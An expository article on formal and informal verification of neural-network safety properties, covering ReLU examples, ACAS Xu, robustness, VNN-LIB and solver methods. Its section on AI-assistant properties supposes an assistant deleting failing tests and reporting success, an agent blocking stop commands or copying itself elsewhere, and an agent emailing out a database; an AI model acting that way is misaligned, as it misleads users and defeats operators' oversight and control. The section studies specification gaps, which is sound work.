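# Formal and informal verification of machine learning safety properties

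## What it means to verify a safety property

Verifying a safety property of a machine learning system means showing that the system never does a specified unsafe thing. For example, a network that steers an aircraft away from others must never turn it towards one of them, and a robot's controller must never set a speed above some limit. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the property holds for every input in a stated set. Informal verification is an argument based on tests, study of the system's internals and expert judgment, and it falls short of proof.

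In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always finishes and always gives the right result. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that people still build such proofs in Turing's way, by proving a small fact about each instruction and then combining those facts. Turing had a mathematical definition of the factorial to compare his routine with. Nobody has such a definition of a cat in a photograph or a correct translation from English into Hindi, so engineers train a network on examples for these tasks instead of writing out the rules. Full correctness is therefore an unrealistic goal for most learned systems, but it is still possible to pick out particular things a system must never do and prove that it never does them. Such proofs are needed because trained networks have defects, which *A Gentle Introduction to Neural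 Network Verification* (Neider, 2025) calls notoriously hard to detect and correct.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) use "verification" to mean letting outsiders check a developer's claims about its training or computing power, through measures such as audits, hardware records and whistleblower protection. This establishes whether an organisation has kept its word, whereas verifying a safety property concerns what the system itself does.

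### A small network

A neural network is a function that turns numbers into other numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by fixed weights and adds up the results, usually with a constant on top. The unit then applies a simple function to the sum. In most networks that researchers have formally verified, this is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise:

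ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Training sets a network's weights. They stay fixed afterward, so the trained network is a mathematical function that one can prove things about. Without ReLU, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Each ReLU adds a bend to the function, and with enough bends a network can approximate any continuous function.

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between -1 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

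h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)

y = h1 + h2

The safety property is that y never exceeds 2.5. For example, y could be the speed, in metres per second, that a controller sets for a robot working near people, with 2.5 as the speed limit.

When x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25, the two sums are 0.75 and 0.25, ReLU leaves both unchanged, and y = 1. When x1 = -0.5 and x2 = 0.8, the sums are 0.3 and -1.3, ReLU changes the negative one to zero, and y = 0.3. Both results are within the limit, but they verify the property for only two of infinitely many inputs.

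A more patient tester could try a grid. With steps of 0.01 each input takes 201 values, which makes 40,401 pairs, and on none of them does y exceed 2.5. To see why even this falls short of a proof, consider a second network, which is the first one with three more units:

h3 = ReLU(x1 - 0.333)

h4 = ReLU(x1 - 0.3335)

h5 = ReLU(x1 - 0.334)

Its output is y + 6000·h3 - 12000·h4 + 6000·h5. The extra terms cancel to exactly zero except when x1 is between 0.333 and 0.334, where they form a spike. At x1 = 0.3335 the spike adds 3 to the output, which breaks the limit for every value of x2. The grid has no points between 0.33 and 0.34, so the two networks give identical results on all 40,401 tests, even though only the network without the spike respects the limit (the bounds that prove this come later). A narrower spike would escape a finer grid, and the same method works against any finite list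 of tests.

Strictly speaking, the number of possible inputs is finite, because a computer stores numbers to limited precision. The common 32-bit format has about 2.1 billion numbers between -1 and 1, hence about 4.5 × 10^18 pairs, and testing every pair at a billion runs a second would take roughly 144 years. An image from the standard collection of handwritten digits has 784 inputs instead of two. A limit on how much y can change between neighbouring points would turn the grid into a proof, but that limit has to be derived from the weights because more runs cannot establish it.

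### Specifications, verifiers and counterexamples

Albarghouthi describes safety as the requirement that a program never reach a bad state, where the task determines what counts as bad. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that calls for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, uses the word more broadly for the most important requirements on a system's behaviour. It notes that the word has a stricter sense in formal methods.

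A specification is a safety property written precisely enough for a machine to check. Albarghouthi writes one as a condition on the inputs (the precondition), a run of the network, and a condition on the result (the postcondition). For the small network, with f standing for the function it computes:

{ -1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 }  y ← f(x1, x2)  { y ≤ 2.5 }

This means that whenever the inputs meet the first condition, the second condition is true after the network runs. Researchers often build the postcondition into the network's last layer so that every problem has the same form. *Fast and Complete* (2020) formulates every problem as checking whether f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a given region. In the example here, f(x) is 2.5 - y.

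A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition. If the speed limit were 1.5, the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5 would be a counterexample, because it gives h1 = 1.5, h2 = 0.5 and y = 2. This single input would be enough to show that the stricter property is false.

A verifier is a program that takes a system and a specification and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri et al., 2025) describes the usual method, which is to look for a violation. The verifier combines a description of the network with the negation of the property, here y > 2.5, and searches for an input that satisfies both. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it can rule out every such input, the property holds. If it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide, it returns "unknown".

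A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question, which *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) describes as finding either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that tries the 40,401 grid points and then returns "holds" is unsound, because it would pass the network with the spike. A sound but incomplete verifier computes loose limits on what the network can output. If those limits satisfy the property, the network must too. If they don't, either the network violates the property or the limits are too loose to tell, and *FAME* (2026) calls this outcome a "don't know" state.

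The scoring of the field's annual competition reflects how seriously its researchers take soundness. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points.

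The organisers generally do not know the right result in advance. Anyone can check "violated" by running the network once on the counterexample, but there is no such quick check for "holds". When two tools disagree, the organisers therefore put the burden of proof on the tool that returned "violated". If its counterexample passes the check, the other tool was wrong. If every tool made the same mistake and returned "holds", this procedure would not expose it.

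### Three questions to ask of any argument for safety

Which inputs does the argument cover, what does it assume, and who or what checks it? Formal and informal verification differ on all three.

A formal proof covers only the inputs that meet its precondition, but it covers all of them, including those nobody has thought of. For example, the small network outputs 3 when x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 0, which doesn't contradict a proof that y stays below 2.5 when the inputs lie between -1 and 1. Tests cover only the inputs somebody tried, and any conclusion about other inputs is an inference. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which went through several months of detailed evaluation (planned tests of a model's behavior and capabilities). Users still found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its public release.

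Both kinds of argument rest on assumptions. A proof mainly assumes that the mathematical description matches the software and hardware that actually run, and that the verifier has no bugs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, says that formal verification gives a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions".

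The main assumption behind testing is that the future will resemble the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. That is a little generous, because if failures are independent, a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. Dalrymple and colleagues also caution that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them, in which case the test results may no longer apply. Such assumptions often go unstated in testing, whereas writing a proof requires stating many of its assumptions.

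A small program can check a finished formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of such a program at a few hundred lines, and people need to understand only those lines, even if they cannot understand the system or the proof. An informal argument needs engineers, auditors or regulators to read the evidence and decide whether it is enough, often with the help of a structured argument called a safety case.

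### Between proof and testing

Much work lies between these two ends. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which provides a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Levels 1 and 2 consist of hand-made and standardised tests. At levels 3 to 5 a computer generates the tests, and the higher levels in this range also take account of the network's internal states. Methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever, but a finite run gives little assurance. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered when the run stops, and level 9 gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure. They describe only level 8 and above as offering strong guarantees.

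The network with the spike shows the limits of a probabilistic guarantee. If inputs are spread evenly over their range, x1 falls inside the spike once in 2,000 times, so the network provably breaks the limit on at most one input in 2,000. That might be enough for some uses, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has discovered x1 = 0.3335 and can send it every time.

Inspecting a network's internals provides another kind of evidence. Anyone who reads the weights of that network will notice the 6000s, and asking what those three units are for may reveal the spike without any testing. Large networks are harder to understand, and interpretability research tries to explain how their internals produce their behaviour. Unlike a test, an explanation can apply to inputs that nobody has tried, but somebody still has to judge whether it is correct and complete. The Singapore Consensus classes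 interpretability, robustness testing and formal proof as verification, which it defines as giving "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) has a shorter ranking for AI agents in companies: simulation, probabilistic bounds, monitors that enforce rules while the agent runs, proofs with a bounded scope, and proofs with an unbounded scope. It treats these methods as complementary, with cost rising along with rigour, and suggests that a company start with simulation and use the more rigorous methods only for its most critical properties. That seems sensible, but a single ranking hides some differences in kind. A monitor can stop a violation as it happens but does not establish beforehand whether the agent would attempt one, so it is odd to call it stronger or weaker evidence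 than a simulation.

### Verification and validation

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, which is taken as given, and "validation" to mean checking whether the specification itself was right. UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), which take their definitions from a 1984 article by Boehm, summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

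One sample requirement in the same slides is that a train's doors shall open when the train is stopped, and the test passes if the doors open once the ground speed is zero. A control system could be proved to meet this requirement for every possible input and still open the doors each time the train stops in a tunnel.

The small network can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a verifier has proved that y never exceeds 2.5. If the robot can injure someone at 1.8 metres per second, it is dangerous even though the proof is correct. If a sensor sometimes delivers 1.5 where the specification allows at most 1, the proof does not apply to those readings. No verifier can catch either mistake from the network and the specification alone, because someone has to inspect the robot and the place where it works.

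Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification, because it requires asking the right questions. A speed limit is easy to state exactly, even if choosing the number takes thought. It is far from clear what postcondition would express the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice.

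## Which safety properties can be written down exactly

A limit on a network's output, such as the speed limit on the small network, is the easiest kind of safety property to write down. It has the form

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the typical verification problem as proving that whenever a network's input satisfies a precondition P, its output satisfies a postcondition Q. P and Q are usually linear, which means they compare weighted sums with constants. Harder properties compare two runs of a network or concern its behavior over time as it controls a machine. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for some of the things people most want from an AI system.

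### A property from aviation

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers then trained 45 small networks to replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

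Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, list ten properties that these networks should have. In words, property 3 is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer. Its precondition in full is:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | -0.06 to 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees either side) |
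| Intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own | at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly opposite) |
| Aircraft's own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest of the five scores.

These numbers cover far fewer situations than the sentence in words does. For example, property 3 doesn't apply at 1,900 feet. At the distances it covers, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. The strongest turn the system can advise is 3 degrees per second, which moves the aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet in that time. If both aircraft are at the same height, property 3 therefore checks the advice when it is too late to help.

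Someone also has to decide which networks a property applies to. Katz and colleagues checked property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks, leaving out the three for which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the loss of vertical separation was at least 60 seconds away. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that two of those three violate the property. These violations may not be defects, since aircraft that will stay at different heights for another minute may not need to turn yet.

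Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but the mistake was in the specification. The behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A violation of property 8, however, showed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which they said retraining would address.

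### Robustness and monotonicity

No range of pixel values means "cat", so a property of an image classifier needs another starting point. Local robustness starts from one example x and requires that small changes leave the network's answer alone:

for every x' with ‖x' - x‖ ≤ ε: class(x') = class(x)

The bars stand for a distance, often the largest change in any single input, and ε is the largest distance allowed. Someone has to choose ε. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to an ACAS Xu network. At one of them, the network's advice stayed the same for all changes up to 0.025 but not for all changes up to 0.05. They expect engineers will have to set the acceptable threshold separately for different inputs.

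A network that labels every image "7" satisfies this formula at every input, so robustness is of little use unless the network is also accurate. The formula also does not cover some changes that people would consider small. Sliding a handwritten digit one pixel to the side turns some black pixels white, and each of those pixels changes by far more than a typical ε.

The formula can also forbid correct answers. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, show a handwritten 0 that a verifier altered slightly until the network classified it as a 6. The altered image does look like a 6, so the network's answer is reasonable, but it still counts as a violation. To estimate how often this happens, they had nine other networks vote on each altered digit and accepted any label that at least three chose. By this measure, 6.9% of the counterexamples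 were not real errors. The figure was 1.95% for a collection of small colour photographs, where they used thirteen networks and required four votes. They also checked the results for one digit network by hand, and their counts come to 79 acceptable answers among 695 counterexamples, or about 11%, although they report 12.86%.

It might seem better to require robustness around every possible input, but no classifier that uses more than one label could meet that requirement. Somewhere between an image that it labels "3" and one that it labels "8" there is a boundary, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be as close together as one likes. Katz and colleagues therefore define global robustness by limiting how much the scores may change:

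for every x and x' with ‖x - x'‖ ≤ δ: each output changes by at most ε

They could prove this only for small networks. A related property, Lipschitz continuity, limits the change in the output to K times the change in the input. If we measure the input change by whichever of the two inputs changes more, K is 2 for the small network and about 6,000 for the version with the spike. This is why we learn so little about the second from a grid that is fine enough for the first.

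Monotonicity also compares two inputs. Suppose that x1 in the small network measures how far away the nearest person is. The robot should never speed up because that person comes closer:

for every x and x' with x1 ≤ x1' and x2 = x2': f(x) ≤ f(x')

The small network has this property, because increasing x1 never lowers either of its two ReLU units. The network with the spike doesn't. When x2 = 0, the speed it sets falls from about 3.67 at x1 = 0.3335 to about 0.67 at x1 = 0.334. Checking monotonicity exposes the spike without requiring a speed limit, but a controller that always sets a speed of 10 metres per second would also pass. Albarghouthi describes how researchers made a network closer to monotone by using a verifier's counterexamples to retrain it.

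### Staying out of unsafe states

When a network steers a physical system, each output changes the situation in which the network runs next. Let s(t) be the state of the whole system at step t, including positions and speeds, and let g describe how the state changes after the network's output:

s(t+1) = g(s(t), f(s(t)))

for every s(0) in I and every t ≥ 0: s(t) is not in U

I is the set of starting states and U is the set of unsafe states. This property is harder to write down than one about the network alone, because g has to describe the physical world (researchers call such a description a world model).

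Bak and Tran (2022) wrote this property for the aircraft networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. In their starting states, the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's operating range. In the unsafe states, they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. The networks give advice once a second. For g, Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows all advice exactly and immediately.

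Even under these favourable assumptions, the property is false. In one counterexample, an intruder approaches from behind while the steered aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turns the aircraft back into it. Property 3 concerns only one run of one network, so it could not have ruled this out.

### The file a verifier reads

Most verifiers read specifications in a format called VNN-LIB, which the field's annual competition also uses. The network itself is in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the speed limit for the small network takes three lines:

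```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (> Y0 2.5))
```

X0 and X1 are the inputs, numbered from zero, and Y0 is the output. The last line negates the speed limit because a VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample the verifier should look for.

The user has to negate the property by hand, which makes mistakes easy. Suppose someone swaps two numbers in the first line, so that X0 must be at least 1 and at most -1. No input can satisfy that, so a sound verifier will correctly report that there is no counterexample for any network, including the one with the spike. The user will then believe that the network stays within the limit.

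Long files make such slips harder to notice. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that local robustness takes one line of mathematics, but the VNN-LIB file for a single small image is a couple of thousand lines long. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists deeper problems with version 1.0 of the format. Version 1.0 has no formal grammar, so different verifiers read incompatible variants. It doesn't define precisely what a file means, so nobody can prove that a tool interprets one correctly. It also allows only one network with one input and one output, so users who want to compare two runs, as monotonicity requires, have to merge two copies of the network into one file.

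Version 2.0 adds a grammar, a mathematical definition of what each file means, and a way to declare that two networks are the same. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks proofs, to make sure it is consistent. These changes remove ambiguity about what a file means, but the file with the swapped numbers would still be valid.

### What training optimises, what the verifier checks and what the user meant

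Cordeiro and colleagues argue that people often work with several versions of a property without noticing that they differ. Engineers train for robustness by making the worst small changes they can find to the training examples and then reducing the network's error on the changed examples, whereas a verifier checks a formula. Both research communities assume that training can in principle aim at the property the verifier checks, but they have no shared language to ensure that it does. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found discrepancies even for simple robustness properties. One reason is that robustness has no single definition. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, observe that research has produced numerous notions of it, some only implicit.

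Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness as a limit on how far the output moves, whereas Afzal and colleagues require the class to stay the same. Suppose a small change to an image of a road sign moves a network's scores for "stop" and "speed limit" from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. Each score moves by only 0.02, but the class changes. If the scores move from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40 instead, the class stays the same although each score moves by 0.39. A network trained to meet one definition can therefore fail a check of the other.

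The written property may also differ from what the user meant, because people think in terms of speeds, switches and pedestrians, while a verifier works on lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap. For example, a system may store "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Checking the two values separately takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs, so users commonly let the verifier consider every value from 0 to 1. It may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which means neither "no" nor "yes".

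The gap is wider for images. The user cares about the pictures a camera will take, but in most cases nobody can define that set, so specifications usually cover small regions around the training images. A proof over those regions does not cover real pictures that fall outside them.

Cordeiro and colleagues favour a single language in which people write a property once, and a program then uses it to produce both the training objective and the verifier's file. The prototype Vehicle already does this for some properties, and it also lets the user describe how real-world quantities become numbers. Using one specification for both would keep training and checking consistent. Someone would still have to judge whether the property is what the user meant, including when an AI writes the specification.

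### Three properties of an AI assistant

Dolcetti and colleagues note that generating text or images differs so much from classification that it is more difficult even to identify the properties worth verifying. People often want an AI assistant not to deceive its user, to accept correction and to stay within its authorised scope.

For deception, a natural first attempt is:

for every conversation h and every statement s in the reply to h: s is true

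Nobody has a program that can decide whether any given statement is true. Suppose one existed, and a formula used it to require that everything an assistant says be true. A user asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the two tests that fail and reports that all tests pass. The formula permits this report because it is true, even though it misleads the user. The formula also forbids honest mistakes, such as giving a departure time from a timetable that the railway changed an hour ago.

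One could instead require that the assistant never assert anything it considers more likely false than true. This excuses the mistake about the train, but it still permits the report about the tests, and it requires a reliable way to determine from the network what the assistant considers likely. One could also forbid any reply that makes the user's beliefs less accurate. This catches the deleted tests, but it also stops a medical assistant from honestly passing on a positive test result that happens to be wrong.

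Accepting correction looks easier, because a stop command is a definite event:

for every time t: if the agent receives a stop command at t, it takes no action after t + k

An agent is an AI system that acts on its own, for example by running commands on a computer, and k is the number of steps it may take before stopping. An agent that blocks stop commands from reaching it satisfies this formula, since it never receives one. So does an agent that starts a copy of itself on another machine and then stops when told to. But if k is small, the formula forbids an agent halfway through moving a database from finishing the move, even if stopping there would destroy the data.

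Adding a rule that the agent must never make a stop command less likely to arrive would deal with the blocked channel. But the rule would also forbid the agent from repairing its own errors, because after a repair the operator no longer has a reason to send a stop command.

Authorised scope is the most promising of the three. The operator can write a list L of permitted actions, each with its permitted targets:

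for every time t: the action at t is in L

An ordinary program can check, as an agent runs, that every action it takes is on a list of allowed actions. If the list allows the agent to read a customer database and to send email, though, the agent can email the whole database to a stranger using only listed actions. A further rule could forbid sending anything from the database to an outside address, but this would also prevent the agent from emailing a customer the details of their own order.

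When a scope rule fails, the operator can write a more careful one that a machine can still check. The operator may never finish the list of rules, but every version of it is an exact specification. Revised rules against deception rely on words such as "true", "considers" and "beliefs", which no verifier can evaluate. Rules about correction are only partly exact, because the stop command can be specified exactly but the rule against preventing it depends on what would otherwise have happened.

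### Safety as a fact about the world

In an online discussion titled *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?*, one commenter argues that nobody can prove safety properties, because they are "statements about the world, not about mathematical objects". A theorem can only be about what its formulas describe, but whether an aircraft is safe depends on whether people get hurt, which depends on worn sensors, tired operators and much else that no formula includes.

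This is a valid objection to the claim "we have proved that this system is safe". The usual reply is that a proof can still cover a proxy, meaning a mathematical property that makes harm unlikely if certain assumptions about the world are true. Cordeiro and colleagues describe how such a proof could be built in three steps. The first step is to prove a property of the network. The second is to prove that any network with that property behaves acceptably when real-world quantities are converted into its numerical inputs and its outputs are converted back. The third is to prove that a program containing such a component has the property the user wants.

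The reply concedes a good deal, because all of these steps are about mathematical objects and somebody still has to argue from the program's property to the safety of people. That argument rests on evidence about the world, and the proof does not strengthen it. Another commenter in the same discussion notes that even experienced practitioners sometimes get specifications wrong, and suspects that formal methods offer little help with a mistake such as a reward with the wrong sign, which would train a system to do the opposite of what its developers want.

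A proof about a proxy is still useful when the proxy is close to what people care about. "The aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same height" is close to "the aircraft never collide". If someone proved the first property under Bak and Tran's assumptions and two aircraft collided anyway, investigators would know that an assumption had failed or that the proof did not describe the system that was flying. A counterexample can be informative even when the assumptions are unrealistic. Real intruders sometimes fly straight, so a system that steers into one under ideal conditions has a defect that the complexity of real conditions does not excuse.

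The reply is much weaker for deception. Even a proof that every statement in a model's output is true, which would be extremely hard to obtain, would not rule out the misleading report about the deleted tests.

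## How a proof over every input is computed

A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs because it calculates with ranges and formulas instead of individual numbers. For example, proving that the small network's output never exceeds 2.5 takes only a few lines. The network's inputs x1 and x2 lie between -1 and 1, and its output is y = h1 + h2, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2).

Interval arithmetic and a relaxation both fail to prove the limit. Dividing the inputs into three cases then completes the proof.

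### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in a network, one layer at a time. Both x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 lie between -2 and 2. ReLU changes negative values to zero, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4.

This range is correct, since no permitted input gives a y outside it, but it doesn't prove that y stays within the limit of 2.5. A verifier that used only interval arithmetic would therefore return "unknown". The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two units separately and adds their maximums, which cannot occur together. Unit h1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1, and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 = -1.

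The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it remains practical for networks with millions of weights.

### The triangle relaxation

A relaxation is a simpler, looser description of a network that covers everything the network can do. The usual relaxation of a ReLU unit encloses its bent graph in straight lines. Let z be the sum that enters the unit and h the unit's output. If z lies between -2 and 2, then h is 0 at the lower end and 2 at the upper end. The graph never rises above the straight line between those two points, so

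h ≤ (z + 2)/2

If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then h is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z - l)/(u - l). These three bounds form a triangle that contains every possible pair of z and h. A stable unit, whose sum z never changes sign, needs no triangle because h is either always z or always 0.

Neither unit in the small network is stable. Applying the upper edge to both gives

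y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 - x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

This is tighter than 4 because the formulas record that a higher x2 increases one sum and reduces the other, so x2 cancels out. But 3 is still above 2.5, so the result is again "unknown".

At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the triangles allow h1 and h2 to both be 1.5, which gives y = 3. In the real network they are both 1 at that point, so y = 2. A relaxation can therefore produce a violation that does not exist in the network, so a verifier has to run the network on a suspected counterexample before reporting it.

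### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a verification problem into cases and bounds each case separately. In a ReLU network, it makes sense to split at the bend. The unit's output h is exactly 0 when z ≤ 0 and exactly z when z > 0, so neither case needs a triangle for that unit.

The first case covers the inputs for which x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Here h1 = 0, and the triangle for h2 gives y ≤ (x1 - x2 + 2)/2, which is at most 2. That is within the limit, so this case needs no further work.

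For all other inputs, x1 + x2 is positive and h1 = x1 + x2. The triangle for h2 gives y ≤ (3·x1 + x2 + 2)/2. This bound can still reach 3, so this case needs another split, on the sign of x1 - x2. If x1 - x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2. If x1 - x2 > 0, then y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 - x2) = 2·x1, which is also at most 2.

Every permitted input belongs to one of these three cases, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. Two ReLU units have four combinations of positive and negative sums, but the proof needed only three cases because the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 did not need a second split. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10^90 combinations, so a verifier can finish only if its bounds settle large groups of them at once.

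A verifier can also split the input range. If we cut the range of x1 at 0.5 and draw new triangles for each part, the bound is 2.4 for the upper part and about 2.14 for the lower part, so two cases are enough. Even interval arithmetic succeeds if we cut the range of x2 into four strips of width 0.5. In the strip from 0 to 0.5, h1 is at most 1.5 and h2 is at most 1, so the bound is exactly 2.5. The other three strips give the same bound.

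Splitting inputs suits networks that have only a few of them. Cutting the range of every pixel once in a 784-pixel image would produce 2^784 cases. Splitting inputs can also fail to prove a property that is only just true. If the speed limit were 2, the small network would still respect it, but a strip of width w gives a bound of 2 + w, which is above 2 however narrow the strip is. Splitting at the bends proves the limit in the same three cases as before. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and ReLU units for larger ones.

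### Finding the spike

The same procedure finds the defect that the grid of tests missed in the network with the spike. That network adds 6000·h3 - 12000·h4 + 6000·h5 to y, where h3, h4 and h5 bend at x1 = 0.333, 0.3335 and 0.334. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 8,002, which is too loose to be useful here.

Splitting on the three extra units divides the range of x1 at those three values. Below 0.333 and above 0.334 the extra terms add up to zero, so the earlier proof applies. Between 0.333 and 0.3335 only h3 is positive, and the extra terms equal 6000·(x1 - 0.333). If we also take x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 - x2 ≤ 0, the output is

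x1 + x2 + 6000·(x1 - 0.333)

This reaches its maximum of 4.3335 at x1 = 0.3335 and x2 = 1. No triangle remains in this case, so the formula describes the network exactly and the input is a real counterexample.

Many verifiers run a quicker search for counterexamples before attempting a proof. The search starts from some input and repeatedly changes it in whichever direction makes the output worse. It would probably miss the spike, because nothing outside the strip between 0.333 and 0.334 indicates that the spike is there.

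### Constraint solving

*Reluplex* (the name combines "ReLU" and "simplex") applied this reasoning to networks with hundreds of units in 2017. The simplex method is a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU is not linear, so simplex cannot handle it directly. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output. They let the values of these variables temporarily violate the ReLU function, as long as the algorithm eventually corrected them.

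Suppose the speed limit were 1.5, so that the algorithm looks for an input with y of at least 1.5. In slightly simplified form, the search could go as follows:

1. Every variable starts at 0. Since y is too low, the algorithm raises it to 1.5.
2. Now y is no longer equal to h1 + h2, so the algorithm raises h1 to 1.5.
3. Now h1 is no longer equal to ReLU(x1 + x2), so the algorithm raises the sum to 1.5 by setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5.
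4. This makes x1 - x2 equal to 0.5 while h2 is still 0, so the algorithm raises h2 to 0.5 and y to 2.

All the equations now hold, and the algorithm has found a counterexample without splitting into cases. With the original limit of 2.5, the repairs would never succeed. Reluplex therefore counts its repairs to each unit. The version that Katz and colleagues tested split on a unit after five repairs. The limit holds if simplex finds no solution in any of the resulting cases.

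Two further techniques reduce the number of cases. After each split, the algorithm recalculates the ranges of other variables, which often makes more units stable. In tests by Katz and colleagues, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to make all the others stable. The algorithm also works out which split caused a contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can return directly to the fifth without trying the alternatives to the sixth, seventh and eighth.

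General-purpose tools did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple problems about the aircraft networks to four constraint solvers and to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two of the constraint solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the other five, apparently because those required splitting into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

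Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), Marabou began as a from-scratch implementation of the same procedure, with its own engine for linear problems. Researchers have since used it for a wide range of verification tasks.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Programs such as Gurobi already solve problems of this type for purposes like scheduling, so one can describe a network in this form and leave the splitting to them. Each ReLU unit that is not stable needs a switch d, which is either 0 or 1. For a unit whose sum z lies between -2 and 2, the conditions are:

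h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z

h ≤ 2d

h ≤ z + 2(1 - d)

The description is exact because these conditions force h to equal z when d = 1 and 0 when d = 0.

The solver first lets d be any number between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear. Adding the last two conditions then gives 2h ≤ z + 2, the upper edge of the triangle. Next, the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, as the proof above split on the sign of a sum. Mixed-integer programming is thus another way to combine a triangle relaxation with branch and bound.

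The 2s in these conditions come from the range of z, which has to be calculated first. Narrower ranges give better triangles and leave fewer switches to fix. Ladner and colleagues report that for smaller networks, α,β-CROWN, the 2026 competition winner, finds tight ranges with a faster method and then uses mixed-integer programming.

### Linear bounds on graphics processors

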